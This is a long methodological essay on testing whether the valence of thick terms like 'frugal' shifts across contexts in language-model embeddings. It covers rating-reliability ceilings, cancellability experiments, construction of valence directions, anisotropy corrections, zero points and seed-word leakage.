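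To use invented numbers, suppose the average ratings of different sentences have a variance of 1.5, and individual ratings of the same sentence have a variance of 2.4. With eight raters, the noise in each average has a variance of 2.4/8 = 0.3. The remaining 1.2 comes from real differences between sentences, so R_human = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and the ceiling is √0.8 ≈ 0.89. If a model's scores correlate with the average ratings at 0.60, the estimate of r_true is 0.60/0.89 ≈ 0.67.

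*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this calculation for data in which the number of raters or the amount of disagreement varies between items. It suits thick terms because people probably disagree more about "frugal" in some sentences than in others. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each, so two sentences about Tweedy are far too few to estimate a ceiling.

The ceiling also helps explain a poor result. On one group of distorted speech recordings, a model that predicts sound quality correlated with human ratings at only 0.392, compared with 0.873 for the full collection. The ceiling for that group was 0.701, so noisy ratings accounted for part of the drop, but a better model could still have scored much higher.

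Judging words in sentences seems to be harder than judging them alone. In the study by Kolling and colleagues, the reliability of a single person's rating was 0.40 for isolated words, 0.27 in the lowering sentences and 0.24 in the raising ones. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n ratings is:

R_n = n × R_1 / (1 + (n − 1) × R_1)

Starting from R_1 = 0.24, and supposing that a model's true correlation with human judgment is 0.70, we get:

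| Raters per sentence | Reliability | Ceiling | Correlation we would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

With one rater per sentence, a researcher could easily dismiss a fairly good model.

Some studies use a lower benchmark, the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses it alongside the ceiling. With the same reliability, one rater would correlate with the average of seven others at only about 0.41. A model that exceeds this benchmark predicts the group average better than a typical rater does, but may still fall well short of the ceiling.

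A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even if its neutral point is wrong. Kolling and colleagues had language models rate the same words by answering questions, and the models' combined ratings correlated with people's at 0.64 to 0.73 but were about a point lower on average. Correlation ignores a constant difference like this, so researchers who want to claim a flip in valence also have to compare the signs.

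The ceiling for shifts can be lower than the ceiling for the ratings themselves. Suppose many words are each rated in two contexts, and the average ratings in each context have a variance of 1, of which 0.28 is noise (about what eight raters would give). If the ratings in the two contexts correlate at 0.5, their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the noise in the two averages is independent, it adds up to 0.56, so the difference has a reliability of 0.44 and a ceiling of 0.66. Using twenty raters per sentence would raise the ceiling to about 0.81.

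## Whether pleasantness captures what makes a term thick

Ratings can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers usually learn a valence direction from pleasantness ratings or sentiment labels, but many words that score high on these don't evaluate anyone. For example, calling a trip a vacation doesn't praise anyone, yet "vacation" scores 8.53 and "Christmas" 8.37 on the nine-point pleasantness scale of the standard English ratings, which *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics* draws on.

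Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, call words value-associated if they evoke good or bad feelings but people don't normally use them to express approval or disapproval. "Sunny" is a pleasant example and "homeless" an unpleasant one. Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, points out that being homeless is undesirable, but we need not think worse of a person for living on the streets.

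A sentiment dictionary can give a value-associated word and a thick term exactly the same score. Reuter and colleagues found these pairs in SentiWords, whose scores run from −1 to 1:

| Score | Value-associated word | Thick term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | sunny | honest |
| 0.32 | young | diligent |
| −0.33 | empty | careless |
| −0.71 | moldy | rude |

This dictionary gives "sunny" and "honest" the same score, so a valence direction that reproduced it perfectly would put them at the same point. A high correlation with such scores is therefore no evidence that the direction measures evaluation.

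Baumgartner tried to identify evaluative adjectives by sentiment, using Reddit comments that joined two adjectives with "and", as in "generous and friendly", and predicting whether one adjective was evaluative from the sentiment score of the other. The better of two models, which also used whether the adjectives described a living thing, was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for always guessing the more common class. It also labelled more than half of the non-evaluative cases as evaluative. A neighbouring adjective is an indirect measure, so a word's own score might do better, but the pairs in the table suggest that it would still fail to separate thick terms from value-associated ones.

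### Taking the evaluation back

Experimenters have a way of asking about evaluation that doesn't depend on how a word feels. In the cancellability test, a speaker uses a word and then tries to withdraw part of what it conveys:

- "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy."
- "Amy is friendly, but by that I am not saying something positive about Amy."

Participants rate whether the speaker contradicts herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). For comparison, some other speakers deny part of a word's meaning, by calling something a couch and then saying it isn't furniture. Others deny something a listener would infer, by saying "There is the door" and adding that they don't want a visitor to leave.

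Willemsen and Reuter (2020), in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, gave 205 people sentences of one kind each, with four items per kind. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, repeated the test with 779 people and six thick terms of each valence, which they paired so that the positive and negative terms had sentiment scores of similar strength. These are the average contradiction ratings, with the 2021 figures for thick terms taken from sentences about a person's behaviour:

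| What the speaker withdraws | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a negative thick term | 7.17 | 7.29 |
| Evaluation of a positive thick term | 5.81 | 5.98 |
| Part of a word's meaning | 7.17 | 7.33 |
| An inference specific to the conversation | 3.74 | 2.70 |

Thick terms scored much closer to meaning than to inference, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest pragmatic view. Willemsen and Reuter call the gap between positive and negative thick terms the polarity effect. It also appeared in the 2021 sentences about character, at 7.21 against 6.22. The scores for individual words overlapped a little. In the sentences about behaviour, "compassionate" scored 6.60 and "cowardly" 6.45.

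Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the effect in several kinds of sentence and also with thin terms, so whatever causes it isn't specific to thick terms.

Willemsen and Reuter found in 2020 that the positive words evaluate more strongly than the negative ones. Participants rated the positive behaviour 8.1 for goodness and the negative behaviour 7.1 for badness. Yet another group was stricter about the negative words. Their agreement that a speaker who didn't mean to evaluate should have avoided the word averaged 6.9 for negative words and 5.8 for positive ones. Stronger evaluation therefore doesn't explain the strictness. Perhaps people are stricter about negative words because careless use of them can damage someone's reputation.

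Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, prefer another explanation. We expect a minimum of decency from people, so "friendly" can report that someone met the minimum without praising them. "Cruel" has no such use because nobody expects a minimum of cruelty. Willemsen and colleagues asked 700 people about speakers who claimed to mean a word in a fully neutral way. For positive thick terms, the average contradiction rating was 4.90, near the middle of the scale, but the most common answers were 1 and 9. This split fits the view that the same word has two uses better than the view that people generally tolerate careless praise.

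### Descriptive words with the same valence

These experiments don't show how much of the behaviour of thick terms comes from pleasantness alone. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), a conference paper, combined a cancellability task with a Cloze task, in which people fill in a missing word. Valence predicted the results of both tasks for thick terms, and so did patterns of word co-occurrence in large collections of text. The paper concluded that automatic pleasant and unpleasant associations have a key role in how thick terms combine description with evaluation.

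In *Thickness is more than affective valence* (*Cognitive Science*, February 2026), the same group tried a harder comparison, between thick terms and descriptive words of similar valence in English, Dutch and Italian. They again used cancellability and Cloze tasks, and added free associations, the words that come to mind when people read a given word. Thick terms still behaved differently from the carefully matched descriptive words, so valence can't be all that distinguishes the two.

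The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that contradiction ratings followed this rule:

C = 2 + 3|p| + 2t

Here p is a word's valence from −1 to 1, and t is 1 for a thick term and 0 for any other word. Among thick terms, t is always 1, so valence predicts the ratings perfectly. A thick term with a valence of 0.3 gets 4.9, and one with 0.8 gets 6.4. But "honest", which is thick, and "sunny", which isn't, both have a valence of 0.76 and get about 6.3 and 4.3. That 2-point difference comes from being thick, and a researcher who looked only at thick terms would miss it.

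Matching words for valence doesn't remove other differences between them. Thick moral terms mostly describe people, for example, whereas words like "sunny" mostly describe things, and this could affect how people respond to them. The 2026 result is good evidence that thick terms differ from such words in more than pleasantness, but weaker evidence that the additional difference is evaluative.

The 2026 study also found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms. This seems to contradict the polarity effect, but there are at least two ways to reconcile them. First, the earlier experiments tested English speakers and concentrated on moral terms. Willemsen and colleagues warned in 2024 that the effect might not extend to other languages or to aesthetic and epistemic terms, all of which the 2026 study included. If the effect comes from the harm that blame does, or from expectations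 of decency, there is little reason to expect it with "tasty", and including such words would weaken the overall effect. Second, the 2026 study used Cloze and association data, while the polarity effect concerns how easily speakers can withdraw an evaluation.

Differences in strength are a less promising explanation, since the effect persisted when terms were paired in 2021. The lack of a reliable difference also does not show that the difference is zero. For English moral terms, the polarity effect has appeared often enough that researchers should still test positive and negative words separately.

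### "Truly honest" and "truly sunny"

If sentiment scores can't identify evaluative words, patterns of use might. "Truly honest" sounds natural and "truly sunny" rather odd. Reuter and colleagues suspected that "truly" and "really" tend to emphasise the evaluation in an adjective, so they counted how often each word came before 45 adjectives in a large corpus of American English. Their score for an adjective x is:

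eval(x) = ½ × (T_x / T_mean + R_x / R_mean)

T_x is the number of times "truly" precedes x per thousand uses of x, and R_x is the same for "really". Their means over all 45 adjectives are about 0.84 and 5.6. Dividing by these means keeps "really", which is much more common, from dominating the score.

For "honest" the counts are 1.34 and 3.88, which gives ½ × (1.60 + 0.69) ≈ 1.15. For "sunny" they are 0.17 and 1.04, which gives about 0.20. The method separates two words that the sentiment dictionary treats as equal. Counts of "very" showed no such pattern, so the result doesn't simply reflect which adjectives people tend to intensify.

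With "awful" and "disgusting" excluded as outliers, a model that used only this score correctly classified 90.7% of the adjectives as evaluative or not, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common class. Its four mistakes included classifying "cruel" as non-evaluative. When Reuter and colleagues applied the model to disputed words, it gave "lewd" an 8% probability of being evaluative and "happy" almost 100%.

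These results are worrying for anyone working on thick terms, because "cruel" and "lewd" are among philosophers' favourite examples. Reuter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a low score means weak evaluation or none. They also note that "truly" has other uses, since a truly rich person is probably a billionaire rather than someone especially admirable. The scores also vary with the source. "Generous" scored 0.63 in the main corpus and 1.51 on Reddit.

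The method also gives one score per adjective, so it can't show whether a particular use of "frugal" praises or criticises. It is more useful for choosing comparison words, such as "sunny" to compare with "honest".

### Mood without praise or blame

Suppose that the score at "frugal" changes sign between these two passages:

- "The family has moved to a cottage by the sea. Their suppers are frugal."
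- "The family has lost all its savings. Their suppers are frugal."

Frugal suppers sound charming in the first passage and bleak in the second, but the speaker doesn't criticise anyone in either. This would be a real flip on a pleasantness direction, and human ratings of pleasantness might well show it too. Even so, only the mood would have changed, not the evaluation. Removing the tone of the other words wouldn't necessarily help, because the frugality itself is pleasant in one case and unpleasant in the other.

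One check is to learn a second direction from judgments of praise and blame, and to score the same vectors on both directions. Willemsen and colleagues (2024) used a suitable rating scale. In their scenario, Andrew either only returns a colleague's "Good morning" or also wishes him luck with a presentation, and an onlooker calls this friendly. Some participants rated how positively the onlooker used "friendly". Others rated the use from 1 (a lot of blame) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (a lot of praise).

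Both ratings were higher when Andrew added his good wishes, and the effects were almost the same size. So this scenario gives a good example of a word whose evaluation weakens without reversing, but it can't teach a model the difference between positivity and praise. For that, the training examples have to include cases where pleasantness and evaluation come apart:

| | Praises or blames | Does neither |
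|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | "The nurse is kind" | "The morning is sunny" |
| Unpleasant | "The landlord is cruel" | "The tenant is homeless" |

With only the "kind" and "cruel" sentences, a direction could separate praise from blame by following pleasantness. The other two sentences, which raters should place near 5, make that harder. Sentences where praise or blame conflicts with pleasantness would help even more, such as ones about a courageous rescuer in a horrifying fire or a swindler enjoying a lavish holiday. *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* may supply some of the labels, since it rates valence and social desirability separately. But people don't always praise a desirable trait, and the two sets of ratings are probably strongly correlated.

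Even a well-made praise–blame direction will probably point partly the same way as the pleasantness direction. Let p and e be the pleasantness and praise–blame directions, each of length one, and suppose that e · p = 0.8. If losing the savings moves the vector at "frugal" by 4 units straight down the pleasantness direction, the praise–blame score also falls, by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, although nobody has blamed anyone. A researcher can subtract the part of the change that pleasantness predicts. If Δh is the change in the token's vector, the remainder is:

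r = e · Δh − (e · p)(p · Δh)

For the suppers, r = −3.2 − 0.8 × (−4) = 0, so the change in mood accounts for the whole fall in the praise–blame score. If the move from Tweedy the treasurer to Tweedy the host lowers the pleasantness score by 4 and the praise–blame score by 5, then r = −5 + 3.2 = −1.8, which suggests that the evaluation changed as well.

A remainder of zero is harder to interpret because criticism is usually unpleasant, so the subtraction may also remove some real evaluation. Reporting both original scores alongside the remainder is better than relying on the remainder alone.

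The researcher can test the new direction on the pairs from the sentiment dictionary, as long as those pairs were not among its training examples. "Honest" should score clearly above "sunny", and "rude" clearly below "moldy". If the words in each pair score about the same, the new direction is probably still measuring pleasantness.

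## Learning a valence direction from words and ratings

A direction for pleasantness, or for praise and blame, has to come from examples. The most common recipe takes the average vector of some positive examples and subtracts the average vector of some negative ones:

v = (1/n) Σ p_i − (1/k) Σ q_j

The vectors p_1 to p_n come from the positive examples and q_1 to q_k from the negative ones. Subtracting should cancel what the two groups share, and averaging should reduce the effect of peculiarities in single examples. The published versions differ mainly in what they average.

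### Averaging words, occurrences or sentences

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used GloVe, a 2014 system that stores one fixed vector per word. They chose three seed words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". The scale's direction was the average vector at one end minus the average at the other. They projected the vectors for the names of animals, professions and other things onto this direction and compared the scores with people's ratings. The median correlation over 52 combinations of category and scale was 0.47. On the valence scale, the correlation was 0.64 for mythological creatures and 0.38 for professions.

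Both ends of the scale were necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected onto the average of one end alone, the median correlation fell to 0.06. Single pairs of words were also unreliable. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A line between one pair of opposites had an average cosine of 0.533 with the average of the other eight lines for the same scale, an angle of nearly 58°. A valence direction built from "good" and "bad" alone could therefore differ a lot from one built from "pleasant" and "awful". A researcher can check for this by drawing many random subsets of the seed words, rebuilding the direction from each, and counting how often the score for the frugal host changes sign.

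The test needs a direction for contextual embeddings rather than fixed word vectors. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) built such directions from BERT in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*. They took opposed groups of adjectives from WordNet, a database of word relations, and collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective. The simpler version of their method averaged the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen occurrences for each end of the scale.

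Opposites tend to have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences. For example, "beautiful" and "ugly" fit equally well in "The weather was ___." So in a second version, Lucy and colleagues hid the adjective and had BERT predict the missing word. They dropped sentences where BERT favoured the adjective's antonyms, then kept the 100 where its synonyms were most probable. This should give cleaner examples of each end of the direction. For valence, however, the direction may also pick up the tone of the surrounding text, because a sentence that makes "kind" predictable is probably a pleasant one.

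Lucy and colleagues also warn that closeness to one end of a scale can reflect any kind of association. Health occupations scored near "unhealthy", presumably because health workers deal with illness, not because they are ill. "Frugal" could similarly score low because people often write about frugality and poverty together.

Other researchers average whole sentences. In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) call their version Concept Vector Projection. They used sentences from a collection of English and Danish literature, 204 that people had rated 7 or higher and 168 rated 3 or lower. The difference between the two groups' average representations gave them a direction, and they scored other sentences by projecting them onto it. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.66 on the literary collection and 0.67 on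 a mixed collection of blogs, letters, news and other texts. The researchers caution that with fewer examples, the direction is more likely to reflect the examples' topics as well.

The follow-up paper *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed cut-offs with relative ones. A sentence counted as positive if its rating was at least one standard deviation above the average for its collection, and as negative if it was at least one below. Directions learned from one collection worked almost as well on the others, though this doesn't establish whether a direction also holds across different contexts of a single word. Both papers used a model that gives each sentence one vector, so neither could have scored an individual word such as "frugal" within its sentence. The method is easy to adapt to individual words by averaging the vectors at "kind", "polite"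 and similar words in short sentences like "He is kind", and separately averaging the vectors at their opposites.

### Vectors crowded into a cone

Researchers measure anisotropy, the crowding of unrelated words' vectors into a narrow cone, as the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports an average of 0.997 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.192 in GloVe.

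A raw cosine means little under these conditions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0.99, two uses of this word are on average less alike than two unrelated words, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly affects it. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the average for random pairs, which here leaves −0.04.

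Signs become unreliable too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every vector has two entries. The first is about 100 for all words and has nothing to do with valence, and the second is 1 for "kind" and −1 for "cruel":

kind = (100, 1)

cruel = (100, −1)

Suppose the vectors for "kind" and "cruel" are (100, 1) and (100, −1), and only the second entry reflects valence. Their cosine is 0.9998, although their second entries are opposites. Suppose also that the positive seed words average (103, 1) and the negative ones (100, −1), where the difference in the first entry is accidental. The valence direction is the difference between these averages, v = (3, 2). The dot product with v is 302 for "kind" and 298 for "cruel", so both words look strongly positive. Subtracting the average vector of ordinary text, say (100, 0), from each word's vector changes the dot products to 2 and −2.

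Centring doesn't solve the whole problem. If the first entry drops to 95 for an occurrence of "kind" somewhere else in a text, the centred vector is (−5, 1) and its dot product with v is −15 + 2 = −13. "Kind" now looks negative because of an irrelevant entry. The cure is to divide each entry by its standard deviation as well, which turns every entry into a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If the standard deviations are 10 and 1, the direction becomes (0.3, 2) and the stray "kind" becomes (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.15 + 2 = 1.85, so the word is positive again.

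Real models contain such entries, which *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls rogue dimensions. In the last layer of the model XLNet, one of the 768 entries averaged 180, while the rest averaged about −0.08. In one late layer of BERT, cosines computed without the most influential entry explained under 5% of the variation in the original cosines. These entries did not influence the models' predictions as strongly as they influenced the cosines, and their values varied with token position and punctuation, so the valence score for "frugal" should not depend mainly on them.

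Lucy and colleagues measured how much z-scoring helps. They removed one adjective from a scale, rebuilt the direction from the remaining ones, and took the cosine between the removed adjective and the new direction, counting it as positive if the adjective fell on its own side. The average of these cosines is their consistency score, C. A scale counts as consistent if C is at least zero at both ends. They started with 723 scales:

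| Vectors | Average C | Consistent scales |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, z-scored | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, selected sentences, z-scored | 0.133 | 512 |

Without z-scoring, BERT did no better than the much older fixed vectors. A cosine of 0.133 is larger than it looks, because these vectors had 3,072 entries and two unrelated vectors of that length usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The scales also included ones such as east to west, which are hard to learn from text, so the averages are weak evidence about valence in particular. It is worth running the same test on any new valence direction and looking at the individual seed words. A seed that falls on the wrong side when it is left out of building the direction probably has a second meaning or is weaker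 than it looked.

μ and σ should come from a large sample of ordinary text, and the same values should apply to both the seeds and the test sentences. Lucy and colleagues used about 370,000 words from Wikipedia.

Ono and colleagues go further with a method called whitening, which also removes correlations between entries:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. In ten standard tests of word associations on seven models, over 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance after whitening. The measured associations became stronger in some cases and weaker in others, so we can't assume that crowding only hides associations or only exaggerates them.

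A correction's effect can also depend on the sentences. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the rankings of LLaMA2 cosines before and after z-scoring. The rankings correlated at 0.96 for English phrases in natural sentences, but at only 0.65 for phrases in neutral ones. It seems sensible to report the scores for "frugal" with and without the correction.

### The widest gap between pleasant and unpleasant words

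Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, avoided these corrections by training a classifier. A support vector classifier finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. Let y_i be 1 if word i is pleasant and −1 if it is unpleasant. In its simplest form, the method finds the shortest vector w, together with a number b, that satisfies this condition for every training word:

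y_i (w · x_i + b) ≥ 1

The gap is 2/|w| wide, so the shortest w gives the widest gap. Since w is perpendicular to the boundary, it can serve as the valence direction.

They trained the classifier on 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "rainbow", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "poison" and "jail", each without a sentence. They then scored a list of 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness. For comparison, they also scored each word by its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant ones. These are the correlations with human ratings in the top layer of each model:

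| Model | Cosine | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| XLNet | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| ALBERT | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| T5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The classifier did better than the cosines in all five models, and by a wide margin in XLNet and GPT-Neo. But the cosines had no correction for anisotropy, so the table doesn't show that a classifier beats a simple difference of averages on z-scored vectors. The correlations with the 399 ratings are the only evidence that the classifier learned valence, because with 50 training words and hundreds of entries per vector, some boundary will almost always separate any two groups of words perfectly.

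These models date from 2019 to 2021, and the version of GPT-Neo used had 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. Like the results for GloVe and BERT, these figures are historical and don't predict how well the method works on a current model.

### Fitting a line to ratings

Both recipes so far use only words at the extremes. Regression can also use the mild ones, by predicting each word's rating r from its vector:

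r ≈ a + w · h

The fit finds values of a and w that make the squared errors small. Because h has so many entries, the fit also needs a penalty on large values of w, or a similar constraint, to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training words. The fitted vector w is the valence direction.

Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, used data about words in general to score single uses of them. Instead of ratings, they used feature norms, which record the properties people associate with a word, for example that a brush has bristles. They averaged BERT's vectors over up to 200 occurrences of each word, fitted a regression from these averages to the norms, and applied the regression to single occurrences.

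To test this, they used words with two unrelated meanings and separate norms for each, such as "hose" for watering and "hose" for leggings. They left these words out of training and predicted the features of individual occurrences. The best methods scored 0.50 on one set of norms, where the score measures how near the top of the list the right features came and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, since models often predict sensible features that nobody listed.

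A regression trained on whole words can therefore distinguish some uses of a word. But those uses had unrelated meanings, and the study was not designed to predict valence alone. The harder case, in which a word keeps the same meaning but changes valence, is still untested.

For thick terms, averaging a word's vectors across its occurrences before fitting is probably the right choice. If each occurrence of "cheap" were instead a separate training example with the same dictionary rating, a regression would fit best by giving no weight to whatever in the vector changes with context, which is what the test is supposed to detect.

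### Choosing the zero point

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues' study also shows how the sign of a valence score can mislead. They scored the word "person" at the end of phrases that combined twelve descriptions, one from each of twelve pairs such as young or old and affluent or destitute. The score uses w but leaves out b, so zero doesn't correspond to the classifier's boundary. In GPT-Neo, the average score for "person" was below zero for all 24 descriptions, from about −0.42 with "affluent" to −1.48 with "destitute". Some of this negativity may be real, since half of the "affluent" phrases also contained "stupid". But without an argument that zero is neutral, we can only conclude that "affluent" phrases scored higher than "destitute" ones.

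There are three reasonable ways to set the zero point:

- **The midpoint of the seeds.** Take the point halfway between the positive and negative averages. This is neutral only if the two groups are equally strong. If the positive seeds have an average rating of 8.2 on the nine-point scale and the negative ones 3, the midpoint corresponds to 5.6, not 5.
- **The average of neutral words.** Take words that raters agree in placing close to 5, and average their vectors.
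- **The middle of the rating scale.** With a regression, find the score at which the predicted rating is 5.

These can give different answers. Lyngbaek and colleagues found in 2026 that the average neutral sentence lies off to one side of the line between the negative and positive averages, so a plot of the sentences bends like a banana. Neutral texts have something in common besides a lack of sentiment. Their position along the line also need not be halfway between the two averages.

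To see what is at stake, suppose that before any zero point is subtracted, the positive seeds score 9 on average, the negative seeds 1 and the neutral words 3.8. A regression predicts a rating of 1.4 + 0.8 times the score, which equals 5 at a score of 4.5. "Frugal" scores 6 for the treasurer and 4.2 for the host:

| Zero point | Treasurer | Host | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the seeds (5) | 1.0 | −0.8 | Yes |
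| Middle of the rating scale (4.5) | 1.5 | −0.3 | Yes |
| Average of neutral words (3.8) | 2.2 | 0.4 | No |

The shift is −1.8 in every row, so the word became less positive, but the sign of its valence is uncertain. To support a claim that the sign flipped, the host's score should be below all three zero points (here, below 3.8) by more than it varies across seeds.

I would give the neutral words the most weight, provided they resemble the word under test. "Frugal" is an adjective for people, so I would compare it with "tall" or "bearded" in sentences like "He is tall", not with "table", because nouns might score higher or lower than adjectives for grammatical reasons.

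The zero point should never come from the test word's own scores. If those scores are 6 and 4.2, subtracting their average of 5.1 gives 0.9 and −0.9, so any shift, however small, would become a flip. It is easy to do this by accident with Concept Vector Projection, because its last step standardises the scores, which sets zero to the average of the texts scored. This is harmless for ranking thousands of sentences, but on a set containing only sentences about frugal people, it would guarantee that some came out negative.

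Lucy and colleagues needed a subtraction of this kind for a different purpose. When they replaced occupation names with "person", the word scored much the same on most scales whatever the occupation, because the score depended more on the word itself than on its context. They therefore measured how far each use departed from a typical one. This is a good way to detect a shift, but it doesn't show whether the shift is positive or negative.

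### Keeping the tested word out of the training examples

If "frugal" is among the examples, the direction will contain part of that word's vector, which by itself raises or lowers the score of every use of the word. Suppose "frugal" is one of ten positive seeds. Its vector f contributes f/10 to v and so adds about (f · h)/(10|v|) to the score of any token h. Two uses of "frugal" have similar vectors, so f · h might be about 80 for both the treasurer and the host. In the example above, |v| is 8, the distance between the two seed averages. If we ignore small changes in the midpoint and in |v|, both scores rise by 80/(10 × 8) = 1. The host's score, measured from the midpoint, goes from −0.8 to 0.2, and the flip disappears. If "frugal" were a negative seed instead, the same arithmetic would lower both scores and could create a flip.

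Regression has the same weakness. If the training data include a rating for "frugal", the regression can fit that rating using features that only "frugal" has, which are present in every context.

Close synonyms such as "thrifty" and "economical" have similar vectors and cause a milder form of the problem, so they should be removed too. So should "stingy", which describes similar behaviour with the opposite evaluation. If "thrifty" is a positive seed and "stingy" a negative one, the direction would partly measure which of the two "frugal" resembles more. That might well change between the treasurer and the host, but the change would not show that "frugal" had moved along a general scale that also separates "kind" from "cruel". WordNet's lists of synonyms and antonyms help identify the words to remove. If the examples are whole sentences, any sentence containing one of these words has to be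 removed as well.

Standard seed lists need the same check. The 25 pleasant words that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues took from earlier work include "honest", "loyal" and "gentle", as well as "rainbow", "sunrise" and "vacation". A direction trained on that list could place "honest" above "sunny" only because "honest" was on the list.

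## Separating the word from the sentiment of its sentence

Even a direction learned without "frugal" can give that word a misleading score, because the word's vector also reflects the sentiment of the rest of the sentence. The word could then seem to change valence when only that sentiment has changed.

### Pleasant words in unpleasant sentences

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, placed the same words in sentences that agreed or clashed with their valence. They used lists of words that people had rated for pleasantness and took the vector at each word from GPT-2, a 12-layer decoder released in 2019. Each word appeared in four contexts:

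- Random: a context drawn from Reddit.
- Neutral: "This is WORD."
- Agreeing: a sentence that matched the word's rating. Words rated 7.5 or higher on a nine-point scale followed "It is very pleasant to think of", and words rated below 2.5 followed "It is very unpleasant to think of". Milder words got the same sentences without "very", and words rated from 4 to just under 6 followed "It is neither pleasant nor unpleasant to think of".
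- Clashing: the same sentences swapped, so that a word like "murder" followed "It is very pleasant to think of". The middle group kept its sentence.

The score compares a word's vector w with the vectors of 23 pleasant seed words, a, and 23 unpleasant ones, b:

s(w) = (mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)) / SD cos(w, x)

The standard deviation in the denominator is over all 46 seed words x. For each layer and context, Wolfe and Caliskan then correlated all the words' scores with the human ratings.

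At layer 8, the correlations for the random, neutral and clashing contexts lay within 0.01 of each other. They separated in later layers. These are the results for a list of 399 words, where the last column shows the top layer after a correction:

| Context | Layer 11 | Top layer | Top layer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
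| Clashing | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The correction deals with anisotropy, which was severe in the top layer. Eight of the 768 entries there made up more than 80% of a vector's length. Wolfe and Caliskan subtracted the average vector and removed the eight directions along which the vectors varied most. This recovered much of the information about valence but did not reduce the effect of surrounding sentiment. The gap between agreeing and clashing contexts was 0.28 before the correction and 0.31 after.

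The clashing contexts are the most useful for thick terms. "Murder" is still a negative word in "It is very pleasant to think of murder," and human raters would presumably say so. A good measure of contextual valence should therefore give "murder" nearly the same score in both sentences. The fall in correlation from 0.77 to 0.55 suggests that GPT-2's vectors absorb some of the sentence's tone. But if tone had completely determined the scores, the correlation in clashing contexts would have been negative, so the word still mattered more than its sentence at layer 11.

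Part of the fall may come from repeated wording rather than tone. In both the agreeing and the clashing conditions, the seed words appeared in agreeing sentences. In the clashing condition, "It is very pleasant to think of" therefore came before both "murder" and the pleasant seed words, and the traces it left in their vectors could have made them similar. A researcher testing "frugal" can avoid this by placing all the seed words in the same neutral sentence.

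The pattern also depends on the model. In XLNet, the four contexts gave the most similar results at layer 4 and the least similar at layer 11. In RoBERTa, an encoder, the results diverged starting at the first layer.

### What a correlation across words leaves out

These correlations show whether GPT-2 ranks words roughly as people do. They don't show how far any one word moved between contexts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of three words fit the human ratings perfectly in a neutral sentence. One new context then lowers every score by 2, and another shrinks every score by 30%:

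| Word | Human rating | Neutral | Every score lowered by 2 | Every score shrunk by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| frugal | 6 | 1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| cruel | 2 | −3 | −5 | −2.1 |

The correlation with the ratings is exactly 1 in all three contexts, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not affect it. Yet "frugal" changes from positive to negative in the first new context and becomes less positive in the second. The matching correlations at layer 8 therefore don't rule out large shifts, as long as all the words shift together.

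A fall in correlation can also have more than one explanation. Clashing contexts may have brought pleasant and unpleasant words closer together, so that other differences between the vectors mattered more. Or they may have moved a few words a long way and left the rest in place. A particular word such as "frugal" would be interesting only in the second case.

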